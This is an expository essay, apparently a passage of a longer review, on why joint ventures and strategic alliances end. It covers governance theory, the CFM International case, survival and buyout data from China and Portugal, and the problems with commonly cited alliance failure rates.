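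Share prices are an imperfect guide to whether a firm was right to end a venture. The parent's shares could fall after a sensible closure if the announcement reveals that the venture had been doing badly. If investors already expect a buyout because the partners announced an option years earlier, the price may hardly move when it happens. An event study could therefore miss much of the benefit of a planned ending.

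## The view that shared arrangements last where conditions suit them

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson wrote that he was "now persuaded that transactions in the middle range", between market and hierarchy, "are much more common" than he had thought. Ménard, in *Mechanisms of Governance*, treats the chapter as a landmark. Williamson's examples of hybrids there included joint ventures and franchising.

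Alliances can be common without being durable. If firms form 1,000 alliances a year and each lasts three years, about 3,000 will exist at any time. According to *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances*, Williamson still had some doubts in 1991, when he cautioned that many alliances might be out of equilibrium, meaning that the partners would sooner or later have reason to change them.

In his 1996 book *The Mechanisms of Governance*, however, he described the hybrid as a form with "its own disciplined rationale". He emphasized that hybrid contracts contain a tolerance zone, within which the partners absorb small problems. A carmaker might accept battery cells that arrive a week late without reopening the terms. The tolerance zone weakens his argument that disturbances make shared control expensive, because only the larger ones require a new bargain.

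### What holds a hybrid together

Drawing on several decades of research, Ménard argues that hybrids last when the shared assets are moderately specific, the range in which Williamson's cost comparison favors a hybrid. The shared assets should also be worth more combined, while the firms' main businesses are better kept separate, as in Hennart's link ventures.

Somebody also needs authority over the joint activity, though in a loose network, such as the biotechnology firms around Boston, sharing information may be enough. European food producers hand some decisions to outside bodies that certify origin and quality. Partners in a research joint venture may create what Ménard calls a strategic center, which has formal power over investment. He expects partners to centralize more decisions as the shared assets become more specific. A strong center reduces the problem of two vetoes because it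 doesn't need both parents' approval for each decision.

Each partner should also have something to lose by leaving. Economists often say that a hybrid is stable as long as the partners expect to gain more by staying than by going. Ménard finds this incomplete because the partners may be unable to measure each other's contributions. A franchisor can charge a royalty on sales, which both sides can check. Contributions to the battery plant are harder to measure, especially if the carmaker's engineers split their week evenly between the plant and the carmaker's own projects. Partners who think the split of gains is unfair may invest less or leave, even when they are better off together. Ménard concedes that researchers know very little about how hybrids other than franchises divide their gains, which is a serious gap in a theory of why they last.

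Partners who expect to deal with each other for years can settle many things without a legally enforceable contract. They accept some inefficiency now for the sake of future business, which helps them adapt to unforeseen events. But partners acting in good faith may disagree about who promised to pay for a retooling. Ménard therefore thinks informal understandings need support from committees, dispute procedures and exit costs.

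Some kinds of experience also help ventures last. Barkema, Shenkar and colleagues (1997), in *Working Abroad, Working with Others*, followed 244 international joint ventures set up by 25 large Dutch firms between 1966 and 1994. The ventures lasted longer if the Dutch firm had already run joint ventures at home or wholly owned subsidiaries abroad. Earlier experience with international joint ventures made no difference on average. Barkema and colleagues suggest that a novice has trouble learning to work with a partner and in a foreign country at the same time. Consistent with this, a follow-up analysis found that firms learned from international ventures only if they had first tried one of the simpler kinds of expansion. However, the effect of domestic ventures was weak until the researchers allowed for one kind of experience substituting for the other.

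### Changing the terms instead of leaving

When conditions change, a partner may leave unless the partners revise their contract. For instance, a carmaker that receives $6 million a year under the original contract but has learned enough to earn $7 million alone will stay only if the partners raise its share.

Renegotiation has its own costs. If it takes $3 million of lawyers' and managers' time to save a partnership worth $1 million a year to the two firms, they need three more years together to recover the expense. They may instead part, or keep terms that no longer suit them.

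*Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances* used a survey of Spanish firms to study what leads partners to renegotiate. The alliances were about four years old on average, and a fifth had already changed their contracts. Renegotiation was more likely when the firm had made specific investments and when the structure didn't suit the work, such as a jointly owned company set up for an exchange that a simple contract could have handled. Managers apparently corrected some of these mistakes before competition forced them to.

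The survey covered only about 80 alliances and did not test whether the renegotiated ones lasted longer. One partner may also have forced some of the changes on the other, since specific investments make a firm easier to exploit. *Alliance Dynamics for Entrepreneurial Firms* finds that small firms are particularly exposed to this. They tend to make larger specific investments without safeguards to match, and they are less likely to adapt an alliance whose structure doesn't fit.

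A change in the business environment had substantially affected 20% of the Spanish alliances, but these were not clearly more likely to be renegotiated, possibly because their partners tended to have written stronger safeguards at the start. In contrast, IESE Insight's *How much should a strategic alliance evolve?* describes a study in which partners adjusted their alliances more when demand and each other's behavior were more uncertain.

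Joint ventures seem to change often after they form. Companies restructured an average of 36% of their joint ventures within five years, according to Ankura (2022). But many of these changes ended the shared arrangement. Bamford, Bhargava and Daniel (2022), in *Ankura’s 2022 Scoreboard of Corporate Partnering Activity*, estimate that about 57% of restructurings were changes of ownership, including buyouts and liquidations. If each restructured venture was restructured only once, roughly 15% of all the ventures changed in some other way while keeping the same owners.

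Bamford and colleagues also report that cross-border ventures with at least one major restructuring short of an exit were more than twice as likely to meet their owners' goals as ventures that stayed largely the same. Restructuring may have caused some of this success, but a venture has to survive for a while before anyone can restructure it, and owners may put more effort into a promising one. Restructuring also takes a median of 39 months longer in a joint venture than in a wholly owned business, which supports Williamson's point about the difficulty of adapting by consent.

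Contracts can give partners time to make such changes. A lock-up keeps them from leaving for an initial period, and Pyle reports a median of five years among contracts that include one. About 12% of agreements instead tie exit rights to performance. In a venture between the tire makers Goodyear and Sumitomo, one trigger for those rights was failure to win 6% of the Japanese market. Such terms let partners decide in advance which shortfalls would allow an exit.

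### CFM International

General Electric and the French state-owned engine maker Snecma founded CFM International in 1974 to make engines for single-aisle airliners. The partners, now GE Aerospace and Safran Aircraft Engines, still owned the venture 50/50 in January 2026, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association.

In *Extraordinary Together*, a history published by GE Aerospace, Stowe (2024) explains that the French company makes the engine's front fan and low-pressure turbine, while GE makes the core, which compresses the air and burns the fuel. FlightGlobal adds that each company owns its own technology and manages its own suppliers. The two companies split final assembly and revenue equally and make major decisions together.

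Each company keeps its profits in its own accounts rather than pooling them, according to GE Aerospace's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*. If an engine sells for $10 million, for example, each partner receives $5 million. If GE makes its core $1 million cheaper, it keeps the whole saving. Under an equal split of profit, it would keep half and would have to convince its partner that it was reporting its costs honestly. The rule gives GE less incentive to improve quality, because if GE pays for an improvement that adds $1 million to the engine's price, it receives only $500,000 of the increase.

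CFM easily meets some of Ménard's conditions. The two firms' technologies are complementary, and a merger would have been very difficult. GE's engine core came from the engine of an American bomber, and Washington at first refused to let GE export it, even for a joint project. Each partner would also lose a great deal by leaving, since CFM engines powered around 75% of single-aisle aircraft in service by 2024.

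CFM fits other conditions poorly. Its fan and core are designed for each other, which makes them highly specific assets, even if the partners can use many of their engineers and factories for other engines. By Williamson's reasoning, such specificity favors a single firm. CFM also has no strong center. Its central team is tiny, the parents do almost all the work, and the chief executive mainly represents the venture to customers and to the parents' senior managers. CFM seems to manage without one because dividing the engine leaves the partners fewer decisions to make together. The division also gives each partner less opportunity to learn the other's technology.

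Gaël Méheust, then CFM's chief executive, offered another explanation when the venture turned 50. He told FlightGlobal that "our strength comes from our disagreements", because having to compromise usually led to wise decisions. He was unlikely to criticise the venture on its anniversary, but his idea is at least plausible for an engine that stays in production for decades, since a bad design choice could do far more harm than a few months of argument.

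The partners had worked together before this venture. GE Aerospace's *Safran and GE Celebrate 40 Year Partnership* dates their joint production of another engine, the CF6, to 1968. In 2008, four years before the CFM agreement was due to expire, they extended it to 2040, and in 2021 they extended it to 2050. These early extensions keep the end of the agreement far off, so neither partner has much reason to prepare for it by ceasing to invest.

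Even with good conditions inside the venture, CFM nearly failed for lack of customers. It went five years without an order for its first engine. In March 1979, two weeks before the partners were to suspend the program, three American carriers ordered engines for 110 older DC-8 aircraft. Had the orders come a month later, researchers might now count CFM as a short-lived failure, despite the same equal shares and division of work. CFM is famous because it lasted, so we can learn little from it about how often ventures with a similar design fail.

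### When the law no longer requires a partner

If a venture lasts only while conditions suit it, its ending may have little to do with any fault in shared ownership. The brewer SABMiller spent 22 years in a Chinese joint venture that made Snow Lager the world's best-selling beer. SABMiller then sold its stake to its partner, China Resources, to prepare for a merger with AB InBev, according to Bain's *Tapping the Unexpected Potential of Joint Ventures*. A study of how ventures end would record this sale as integration, even though a separate deal prompted it.

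Changes in the law can have the same effect on many ventures at once. Desai, Foley and Hines (2004), in *The Costs of Shared Ownership*, examined why American multinationals had made much less use of joint ventures abroad over the previous two decades. During that time, host countries relaxed their limits on foreign ownership, so firms that had needed a local partner could do without one. The United States also imposed tax penalties on joint ventures, which gave firms another reason to avoid them. Desai and Hines (1996), in *“Basket” Cases*, had already found that the American tax reform of 1986 had a significant effect on such ventures.

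Shared ownership itself may still have contributed to the decline in joint ventures' share. Desai and colleagues found that full ownership was most common where firms coordinated production across countries, transferred technology or benefited from worldwide tax planning. A local partner can obstruct all three. If a multinational wants to move production from Turkey to Poland, for example, a partner who owns half of the Turkish factory has good reason to object. Relaxing an ownership rule leads to a buyout only if someone already wants to be the sole owner. The decline also doesn't show that existing ventures were breaking up, because joint ventures' share falls whenever firms set up new subsidiaries without partners.

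China provides evidence on existing ventures. Foreign firms could legally set up wholly owned businesses in much of the country from 1986, but the government effectively barred such businesses from industries including cars, chemicals and soft drinks. It also gave joint ventures tax preferences and wider access. Foreign investors without a partner reported long delays and strong hints to find one. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it agreed to drop export requirements for wholly foreign-owned firms and to let them distribute and service their products in China.

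Kamal and Lovely, in *Evolving Property Rights and Shifting Organizational Forms*, studied 12,443 joint ventures that began between 1992 and 2000 and were still in business in 2006. By then, 79.6% were still joint ventures, 13.6% had become wholly foreign-owned, and 6.7% had become wholly Chinese-owned. Assuming a constant rate, about 3.7% a year moved to a single nationality of ownership. The overall rate at which joint ventures ended must have been higher, since the sample leaves out ventures that closed.

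Most of these partners stayed together after the government had made it easier to part, which is hard to explain if joint ventures are inherently unstable. But some had no choice, because China still limited foreign ownership in several industries. By 2000, however, most new foreign investment was going into wholly owned businesses. Existing partners may have stayed because they had come to value each other, or because separating would have cost too much.

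Kamal and Lovely also used each venture's characteristics in 2000 to predict its later ownership. Ventures with more advanced technology and more exports were more likely to become wholly foreign-owned. Less productive ventures that sold mainly in China were more likely to become wholly Chinese-owned. In their model, the foreign partner contributes technology and the Chinese partner finds local customers. A venture that exports most of its output therefore has little need for its Chinese partner, and one that is no more advanced than its Chinese competitors gets little from its foreign partner.

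This is the best evidence here for the view that conditions determine how long ventures last, because the researchers measured the conditions beforehand. Without such measurements, one could explain any outcome by saying that surviving ventures had the right conditions and failed ones had lost them. But the results fit Hart and Moore's argument about ownership equally well, since control tended to pass to the partner whose contribution mattered more.

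### Why the conditions fail to last

Wholly owned businesses also face new laws, new technology and falling demand. This view explains drift only if it includes a reason why the conditions that support shared ownership fail so often.

Joint ventures may drift toward integration or dissolution partly because they need many conditions to hold at once. Suppose a venture depends on four conditions, each with an independent 3% chance of failing in any year. The chance that at least one fails is then about 11.5% a year, and half of all such ventures would lose one within six years. If the partners could repair half of those failures by renegotiating, the rate of unrepaired failures would fall to about 6% a year, and it would take more than 11 years for half the ventures to have one.

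The two owners also have separate strategies, and a change in either can remove the reason for sharing. In the Spanish survey, a change in the firm's own strategy made renegotiation more likely, while a change in the outside environment had no clear effect. A wholly owned business can also lose its parent's support, but it depends on only one parent's strategy.

Some of the conditions that suit a venture fail because of the partners' daily work together rather than outside circumstances. The partners' skills can become too specific for a hybrid, or one partner can learn to do without the other.

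The people who made the original bargain also leave. Bamford and colleagues report that the median joint venture director serves 30 months, compared with eight and a half years for a director of an ordinary company. At that rate, a 20-year venture will have eight directors in each seat, and each new director has to learn what the previous one promised.

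## How often alliances end, and how often that is failure

Articles for managers often open by warning that most alliances fail. *Simple Rules for Making Alliances Work* (Hughes and Weiss, 2007) puts the failure rate between 60% and 70%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Partner Relations in Joint Ventures* gives 50% to 60% for joint ventures, but notes that people define failure differently. According to strategy+business, half of all alliances "fail to meet expectations". The studies behind such figures measured different things, counting disappointed partners, divested stakes and, in one case, ordinary acquisitions.

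### Where the figures come from

One likely source is a 1988 study by Kathryn Harrigan. According to Nilsson (1995), in *Strategic Alliances*, Harrigan examined 895 alliances from 1924 to 1985, 93% of which had at least one American partner. She counted an alliance as a success only if all its sponsors did, so an alliance could fail this test and still continue for years. In 54.7% of cases, the alliance had not met at least one partner's expectations.

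The test also raises the failure rate by requiring both partners to be satisfied. If each of two partners is disappointed one time in three, and their opinions are unrelated, both will be satisfied in only 44% of alliances. The failure rate is then 56%, although two-thirds of the partners got what they wanted. A wholly owned business has only one parent, so the same rate of disappointment would give a failure rate of one in three.

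Some later writers misreport Harrigan's figure, which counted disappointed partners. Cui and Kumar (2011), in *Termination of related and unrelated joint ventures*, cite her study for termination rates of around 50%. Killing's study seems to have been misreported too. Its participants rated 36% of the 37 joint ventures, or about 13, as poor performers. Banerjee and Mukherjee (2006), in *Joint Venture Instability Under Entry*, write that 36 of the 37 were prone to breakdown, probably because somebody mistook the percentage for a count.

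Nilsson reports that the 33 large American companies in Michael Porter's 1987 study had by then divested half of the joint ventures they had used to enter new industries up to 1980. Divestment is easier to verify than disappointment, but a company may also divest a successful venture because it receives a good offer.

The consultants Joel Bleeke and David Ernst contributed a third version in the early 1990s. In *Collaborating to Compete*, they examined the cross-border alliances and acquisitions of the 150 largest companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, and found that only half succeeded. That rate combines alliances and acquisitions, so it can't show that alliances do worse. Ernst again gave a success rate of about 50% for alliances in his 2005 article with Bamford, and he is now a senior adviser at Ankura. Several of the best-known figures therefore come from the same small group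 of consultants and are not independent.

The failure rate of 60% to 70% is the hardest figure to trace, because Hughes and Weiss attribute it only to "studies". They also write that the number of alliances grows by about 25% a year. If the number of new alliances had grown that fast for a long time, nearly half of all alliances ever formed would have been formed in the last three years. Yet Hughes and Weiss say that alliances rarely produce significant results in the first year or two. A failure rate of 60% to 70% makes more sense for alliances that have reached a certain age, but Hughes and Weiss don't specify an age.

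### One group of ventures, several rates

Yan and Zeng (1999), in *International Joint Venture Instability*, criticized researchers for having no clear concept of instability and no consistent way to measure it. They also said that studies did not make clear how instability relates to performance, and looked at where a venture ended up rather than how it developed.

Banerjee and Mukherjee list some definitions of venture instability. In 1971 Lawrence Franko counted a venture as unstable if the owners liquidated it or one partner bought out the other. Franko and Killing sometimes also counted a shift of control from one partner to the other. Reuer's list of terminations included sales to outsiders. Banerjee and Mukherjee themselves include partial buyouts, after which both partners may still own shares. Most studies equate instability with a short life, according to Mata and Portugal's *The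 Instability of Joint Ventures* (2010).

To see how much the choice matters, suppose researchers follow 100 joint ventures for ten years. In line with Ankura's figures, 50 of them end, and in 33 of those one partner buys out the other. Of the other 17, suppose the owners close 12 and sell or float five. In ten of the 50 surviving ventures, control passes from one partner to the other, but both keep shares.

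| What counts as instability | Ventures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Closure only | 12 |
| Closure or a buyout by a partner | 45 |
| Any end to the partners' shared ownership | 50 |
| Any end to shared ownership, or a shift of control | 60 |

The instability rate could therefore be 12% or 60% for the same ventures. A researcher could also leave out planned endings, as Inkpen and Beamish do. Makino and colleagues found that a tenth of the endings they studied were intended. If the same were true here, the third figure would fall from 50 to 45.

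The choice of sample can have a similar effect. In *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*, foreign parents had bought or divested only 24% of the Chinese ventures by the end of 2014, compared with the usual 50%. The sample contains only ventures that were still operating or that the foreign parent had bought or divested, so it may leave out many other endings. The youngest ventures, formed in 2010, had also had only about four years to end.

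None of these definitions covers a venture that survives in poor condition. Gulati and colleagues describe a partnership in which the airline SAS lost about $55 million in 2005. Both SAS and Lufthansa were considering leaving, but their agreement didn't allow it until 2008. A study of survival would have counted the partnership as a success for three more years.

A partner can also start to compete with a venture without leaving it. Banerjee and Mukherjee give the example of Honda, which set up a wholly owned motorcycle business in India while it still had a joint venture there with Hero. Pepsi and Gillette also opened their own subsidiaries in India alongside joint ventures in much the same business. Such a venture may look stable in ownership records even though one partner has found another way to serve the market.

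Yan and Zeng used "instability" as a neutral term for a process of change that can take several forms. This suits researchers who follow a few ventures closely, since a change in ownership shares may be good for one venture and bad for another. It is less useful for calculating a rate of instability, because researchers must still decide which changes to count.

### How long joint ventures last

Estimates of lifespan vary almost as much as failure rates do. Some are averages and others are medians, which makes them look more alike than they are. A few ventures that last for decades pull up the average. If ventures end at a steady rate, half will have ended after about 70% of the average lifespan. The last column of the table uses that assumption to make the estimates comparable.

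| Source | What it covers | Reported lifespan | Time until half have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrigan (1988) | Joint ventures, mostly with an American partner | Average of 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Kogut (1989) | 92 manufacturing ventures in the United States | About half ended by the sixth year | 6 years |
| *Collaborating to Compete* (consultancy, early 1990s) | Alliances, in a study of 150 large companies | Average of about 7 years | 4.9 years |
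| MIT Sloan Management Review (early 2000s) | Joint ventures in general | Average of 6 years | 4.2 years |
| Ernst and Bamford (consultancy, 2005) | Joint ventures in general | Average of 5 to 7 years | 3.5 to 4.9 years |
| Ankura (consultancy, 2022) | Joint ventures in general | Median of 10 years | 10 years |

Harrigan's and Kogut's figures come from Banerjee and Mukherjee's summary. Kogut's is the easiest to interpret because his method accounted for ventures that were too young to have ended.

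An average lifespan is likely to be too low if it covers only ventures that have already ended. Suppose half of all ventures last two years and the other half last 12, so the true average is seven. A researcher who looks at ventures formed in the past ten years will find that every one that has ended lasted two years. The error is larger when firms form more ventures each year, since more of them are young. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the number of joint ventures announced each year rose from 1,000 in 1991 to 7,000 in 2001. That growth may be why several averages from around that time are so short.

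Ankura says that the median lifespan of joint ventures has stayed at about ten years for decades. That is hard to reconcile with the older consultancy figures, which imply that half of all ventures end within about five years. The samples may differ. For example, the ventures a consulting firm follows are probably larger than most, and large ones may last longer. Ankura's median is also longer than Kogut's data imply, but by less.

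Ankura's 2022 figures still seem to be the most recent. *Partnerships Rewired* (Fernandes, 2026) introduces the firm's latest survey, which covers the partnerships of 2025. Companies formed many more ventures to build AI infrastructure that year, and governments took stakes in some partnerships. We can't learn much about how long joint ventures last from ones formed so recently.

The sources agree more closely on how ventures end. A partner buys the business in 65% of endings according to Ankura, and in 85% according to MIT Sloan Management Review. If half of all ventures end within ten years, then between 8% and 18% of ventures close, pass to an outsider or go public in that time. Kogut argued in Chief Executive that an acquisition is more a sign that the parties value the business differently than a sign of failure or conflict. Even a dissolution could reflect a quarrel between the partners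 rather than a bad business.

A high rate of buyouts fits the idea that joint ventures drift toward a single owner, but some of those buyouts may be rescues. If the carmaker pays a token price for the other half of a money-losing battery plant, the deal will look much the same in ownership records as Hearst's purchase of A&E.

### Compared with businesses that have one owner

Kogut called joint ventures "unusually fragile", but whether they are depends on the comparison. The companies in Porter's study had divested 50% of the joint ventures they used to enter new industries, 44% of the businesses they started themselves and 74% of those they acquired. The sample contained only about 200 joint ventures, all of them attempts to diversify, so the gap of six percentage points between joint ventures and start-ups may not mean much.

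Well-known studies had reported that between one-third and two-thirds of international joint ventures eventually break up. Hennart, Kim and Zeng (1998), in *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes*, made a more careful comparison between joint ventures and wholly owned businesses. They pointed out that any foreign business can fail, and that its parent may sell even a healthy one to raise money or change strategy. A break-up rate for joint ventures therefore means little without a comparable rate for wholly owned businesses.

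One study examined 355 stakes that Japanese companies held in American manufacturers, some in joint ventures and some in wholly owned subsidiaries. It tested whether the parents gave up the joint venture stakes sooner, and whether they did so by selling the stake or liquidating the business.

Comparing the two groups directly could still mislead, because firms may choose joint ventures for riskier projects. Suppose 60% of businesses in unfamiliar industries end within ten years, compared with 20% in familiar ones, regardless of how many owners they have. If firms use joint ventures mostly in unfamiliar industries, joint ventures will end more often even though shared ownership isn't the cause.

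| | Joint ventures | Wholly owned subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar industry | 45 of 75 end | 15 of 25 end |
| Familiar industry | 5 of 25 end | 15 of 75 end |
| Total | 50 of 100 end | 30 of 100 end |

The joint ventures have a much higher total even though shared ownership does no harm in either industry. Hennart and colleagues controlled statistically for differences of this kind. According to *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*, their controls included the parent's size and experience, the industry's growth, how closely the business was related to the parent's own, and whether the parent had bought the business or started it. Porter's figures suggest that the last of these matters a good deal, since the companies he studied divested far more of the businesses they bought than of those they started.

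Hennart and colleagues separated sales from liquidations partly because many joint venture contracts let the partners sell their stakes to each other at set intervals. If joint ventures have shorter lives because these clauses make it easy to leave, they should be sold more often than wholly owned subsidiaries but not liquidated more often.

The results matched this prediction. After allowing for other factors, Hennart and colleagues found that Japanese parents were more likely to end their stakes in joint ventures than in wholly owned subsidiaries. They were more likely to sell them, but no more likely to liquidate them. Most of the other factors that researchers had linked to divestment also affected only sales. Hennart and colleagues concluded that joint ventures have shorter lives, but it is "dangerous" to assume they are therefore more likely to fail.

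This is much more informative than a raw rate, because it removes the ordinary risks of running a foreign business and shows which kind of ending accounts for the difference. But a sale isn't always a success. The other partner is a likely buyer for a struggling joint venture, whereas a struggling subsidiary may have no buyer. Suppose 25 of 100 joint ventures fail, and the other partner buys ten of them cheaply while 15 are liquidated. If 15 of 100 subsidiaries fail and none finds a buyer, the two groups have the same liquidation rate even though more joint ventures failed.

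The study also followed the Japanese parent's stake, not the venture as a whole. A parent that bought out its American partner still had a stake, so the results may omit some cases in which shared ownership ended. Parents probably liquidated only a small share of the 355 businesses, so a modest difference in liquidation rates would be hard to detect.

Even with these limits, the study supports part of the case for drift. Joint ownership seems to make a partner more likely to leave, beyond the usual risks of business. The study gives much less support to the idea that joint ownership causes the business itself to fail.

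### Contractual alliances

All this evidence is weaker for contractual alliances. A joint venture usually leaves records when it closes or its shares change hands, but partners with only a contract can stop working together without any formal step. The contract may remain in force for years afterward, or it may expire while the firms continue under a new one. Without a clear end date, researchers can't calculate a hazard rate.

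Successful alliances also get more publicity than failed ones. Nilsson reviewed 121 articles with "strategic alliance" in the title, published up to 1993, and found that they mentioned more than four times as many successful examples as unsuccessful ones. He quotes a 1990 article that describes a failed relationship as not "the kind of thing you like to write up in a press release". Two-thirds of the articles didn't define a strategic alliance.

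Harrigan's 895 alliances included other forms of cooperation as well as joint ventures, so her 54.7% isn't a rate for contractual alliances alone. A study described in strategy+business followed a large consulting firm's alliances with two technology partners that provided nearly identical services, and found that one alliance was far more profitable than the other. The comparison may help explain why some alliances do better, but two cases are too few to estimate how often alliances end. Hughes and Weiss surveyed 93 companies and found that alliances created more value when the partners had defined their working relationship early on, which also concerns performance rather than survival.

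### What would show that an ending was a failure

To judge whether an ending was a failure, researchers need to know what each partner wanted at the start. Suppose that before the battery plant opens, the carmaker records that it wants 200,000 battery packs a year by the fourth year and expects to sell its half in the eighth. Researchers could then judge the venture without relying on what managers remember after it ends.

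| What happens | Does the venture end? | Did it fail the carmaker? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant meets the target, and the carmaker sells in year 8 | Yes, as planned | No |
| The plant meets the target, and the carmaker accepts a good offer in year 5 | Yes, earlier than planned | No |
| The plant misses the target and closes in year 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The plant misses the target but is still running in year 12 | No | Yes |

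Makino and colleagues came close to this approach by judging endings against the venture's original purpose, but their two categories can overlap. The venture in the second row has achieved its purpose and also ends because of something nobody foresaw.

The battery maker should keep a separate record of its goals, since it may want something different, such as the carmaker's knowledge of mass production. Each firm should also write down its next-best alternative. If the carmaker could have bought the same packs more cheaply from a supplier, the venture was a poor choice even if it met every target. Goals may change for good reasons, but the firms should date each revision and keep the original. Otherwise, a manager could lower a target partway through and later claim the venture had succeeded.

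Some firms already write part of this into their contracts. Ankura describes a biofuels venture in which either partner could leave if annual profit fell below $15 million in any of the first five years. This gives researchers a clear threshold, but it is the least the partners would tolerate, not necessarily what they hoped to earn. In other cases the goals are too vague to test. AstraZeneca's 2001 partnership with three research universities let the company leave every two years if results were poor, but Gulati and colleagues report that its deliverables were unclear, which would have made poor results hard to establish.

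Hughes and Weiss recommend that partners also measure progress before the financial results arrive. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Florida counted the issues that its staff and a partner's staff sent up to a joint committee. In one alliance, the count helped reveal that the partners disagreed about whether to concentrate on Florida or expand into other states. Such a record could help researchers tell whether a venture ended because the partners quarreled or because its market shrank.

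Original goals are not always a fair standard, however, because a venture may miss an inflated target and still be a good investment. Kogut noted that managers who negotiate a joint venture often have to persuade skeptical colleagues in their own company, so they are tempted to oversell it, particularly if someone else will run it. The president of one joint venture told him that the first thing to do was to tear up the business plan.

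Researchers would therefore need similar records for projects that the same companies ran alone. If a company misses half the targets it sets for its own new factories, a joint venture that misses half its targets has done no worse.

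## What causes endings, and which way they go

Joint ownership made Japanese parents more likely to sell their American stakes but not more likely to liquidate them, so sales and closures probably have different causes. The rival explanations also differ in which ending they predict and when it should occur.

| Explanation | Ending it predicts | When it should come |
|---|---|---|
| Governance costs | Buyout if the assets are specific, separation if they are not | When disturbances become frequent |
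| Learning | Buyout by the partner that has learned, or its departure to start a business of its own | Rarely at first, then more often |
| Deadlock | Either, depending on the exit clause and on who has cash | After the partners block each other's plans |
| Planned exit | Buyout by the partner with the option | Near the option date, if the business does well |
| Changed conditions | Either | In the same years for ventures of all ages |

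Growing trust between partners would work against all of these, making endings rarer as a venture ages.

### Joint ventures in Portugal

Mata and Portugal used the timing of endings to compare two explanations, learning and trust. The hazard rate should rise with a venture's age if partners leave once they have learned what they wanted, and fall if years of working together build trust.

Portugal's employment ministry surveys every firm with paid staff each year and records how much of each one foreigners own. Mata and Portugal treated a firm as a joint venture while foreigners held between 10% and 90% of it. They followed 2,234 ventures that began between 1983 and 1999. By 2000, 666 had closed, domestic owners had taken over 617, and foreign owners had taken over 278.

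Buyouts made up 57% of these endings, not far below Ankura's 65%, but the ventures had much shorter lives than Ankura's. A quarter ended within a year and more than half within three. The typical venture had a staff of only about 14, which may explain the shorter lives. The survey doesn't identify the owners, so it misses cases in which one foreign firm sold its stake to another.

The survival rates that Mata and Portugal report imply the following hazard rates for all endings together.

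| Year of the venture's life | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 to 3 | 20% |
| 4 to 6 | 16% |
| 7 to 10 | 13% |
| 11 to 13 | 21% |

Mata and Portugal use an example to show why the fall over the first ten years may not be good evidence for trust. In it, half of 160 firms have a 50% chance of ending each year, and the other half never end.

| Year | Firms at the start | Endings | Hazard rate |
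|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 25% |
| 2 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The hazard rate falls because the fragile firms drop out, leaving a larger share of sturdy ones, even though no firm has become safer.

Mata and Portugal estimated that about 36% of ventures are never at risk of closure and about 36% are never at risk of a foreign buyout, but that all could face a domestic buyout. A cement works, for example, may change hands but is unlikely to close, and many governments won't let foreigners own an airline outright. Among ventures that could close, the risk of closure fell for about five years and then rose. The risk of a foreign buyout began to rise after about six years, while the risk of a domestic buyout stayed flat or fell slightly.

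Mata and Portugal conclude that learning explains the pattern better than trust does. In their view, a foreign firm can learn to operate in Portugal and then do without its local partner, but a local firm has more trouble learning its partner's technology. They think the later closures fit the idea that multinationals leave when a better opportunity appears elsewhere.

However, that account of closures doesn't involve learning. Domestic owners made 69% of the buyouts, with no rise over time. Contracts could also produce an upturn at about the right age. Pyle reported a median lock-up of five years among agreements that include one, so some partners may have left as soon as they were allowed to.

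Mata and Portugal also say that mixing ventures with different risks can make a hazard rate appear to fall, but never to rise. This is true if ventures can end in only one way, but it can fail if partners can also buy them out. Suppose 50 of 100 ventures are weak and have a 20% chance of closing each year. The other 50 are strong and never close, but partners buy 60% of the remaining strong ones each year. In the first year, 10 of the 100 close, a rate of 10%. In the second, 8 of the remaining 60 close, or 13%. The closure rate rises only because buyouts remove strong ventures faster than closures remove weak ones.

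This kind of sorting can't raise the rate for all endings together, so the rise after the tenth year is more convincing. But only ventures formed by 1990 could reach their 11th year before the study ended, so the late rise is based on relatively few ventures and may be due to events in Portugal during the 1990s rather than the ventures' age.

### What closes and what a partner buys

In the Portuguese data, small ventures and those with few university graduates were more likely to close, but neither characteristic affected the chance of a buyout. Ventures the partners started from scratch were also more likely to close than those formed from an existing firm.

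The division of shares had no clear effect on closure, but it helped predict who would become the sole owner. By Mata and Portugal's estimates, a foreign firm with 75% of the shares was nearly twice as likely to take full ownership in a given year as one with 25%. Mata and Portugal (2015), in *The Termination of International Joint Ventures*, add that a partner was more likely to acquire the whole venture if it had increased its share since the start. This fits the idea that lopsided ventures are unstable, but the same pattern would appear if the partner had always planned to buy the venture in stages.

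Some foreign buyouts reversed an earlier decision to share ownership. Foreign owners were more than seven times as likely to take full ownership in a given year if they had owned the firm outright before it became a joint venture than if the venture was newly created. These former sole owners had already run the business, so they probably had less to learn from a local partner.

These results give little support to Williamson's prediction that more specific assets lead to integration. Mata and Portugal used the share of graduates on the staff as a measure of specificity. Ventures with a higher share of graduates closed less often, but neither partner was more likely to buy them. The measure is crude, though, because a degree is also useful to other employers.

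### The Trojan horse tests

Researchers can also look for learning by checking which partner ends up with the business. In the 1980s, some American writers warned that Japanese firms were using joint ventures as Trojan horses, to absorb the American partner's skills and then buy it out or leave to compete with it. Reich and Mankin's 1986 article on the subject was titled "Joint Ventures with Japan Give Away our Future".

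Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999), in *'Trojan horse' or 'Workhorse'?*, tracked Japanese firms' joint ventures in the United States and found that the Japanese partners did not behave this way. Hennart, Roehl and Hagen (2002), in *Are Joint Ventures with Local Firms an Efficient Way to Enter...*, report that of the 58 ventures operating in 1980, the Japanese partner had bought 13 by 1989, the American partner had bought seven, and 21 still had the same owners. The partners had liquidated three or four others, and the figures do not account for the remaining 13 or 14.

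By this count, 13 ventures fit the Trojan horse theory and 28 contradict it. Even if the Japanese partner had caused every liquidation and then started again alone, at most 17 would fit.

The test counts every unchanged venture as evidence against the theory, even those in which a partner might still have been learning. The Japanese partner was the buyer in 13 of the 20 buyouts. If each side were equally likely to buy, the Japanese partner would be the buyer in at least 13 about 13% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But 20 buyouts are too few to rule out a moderate Japanese advantage. The study also began with ventures that existed in 1980, so it missed any that a partner had learned from quickly and already left.

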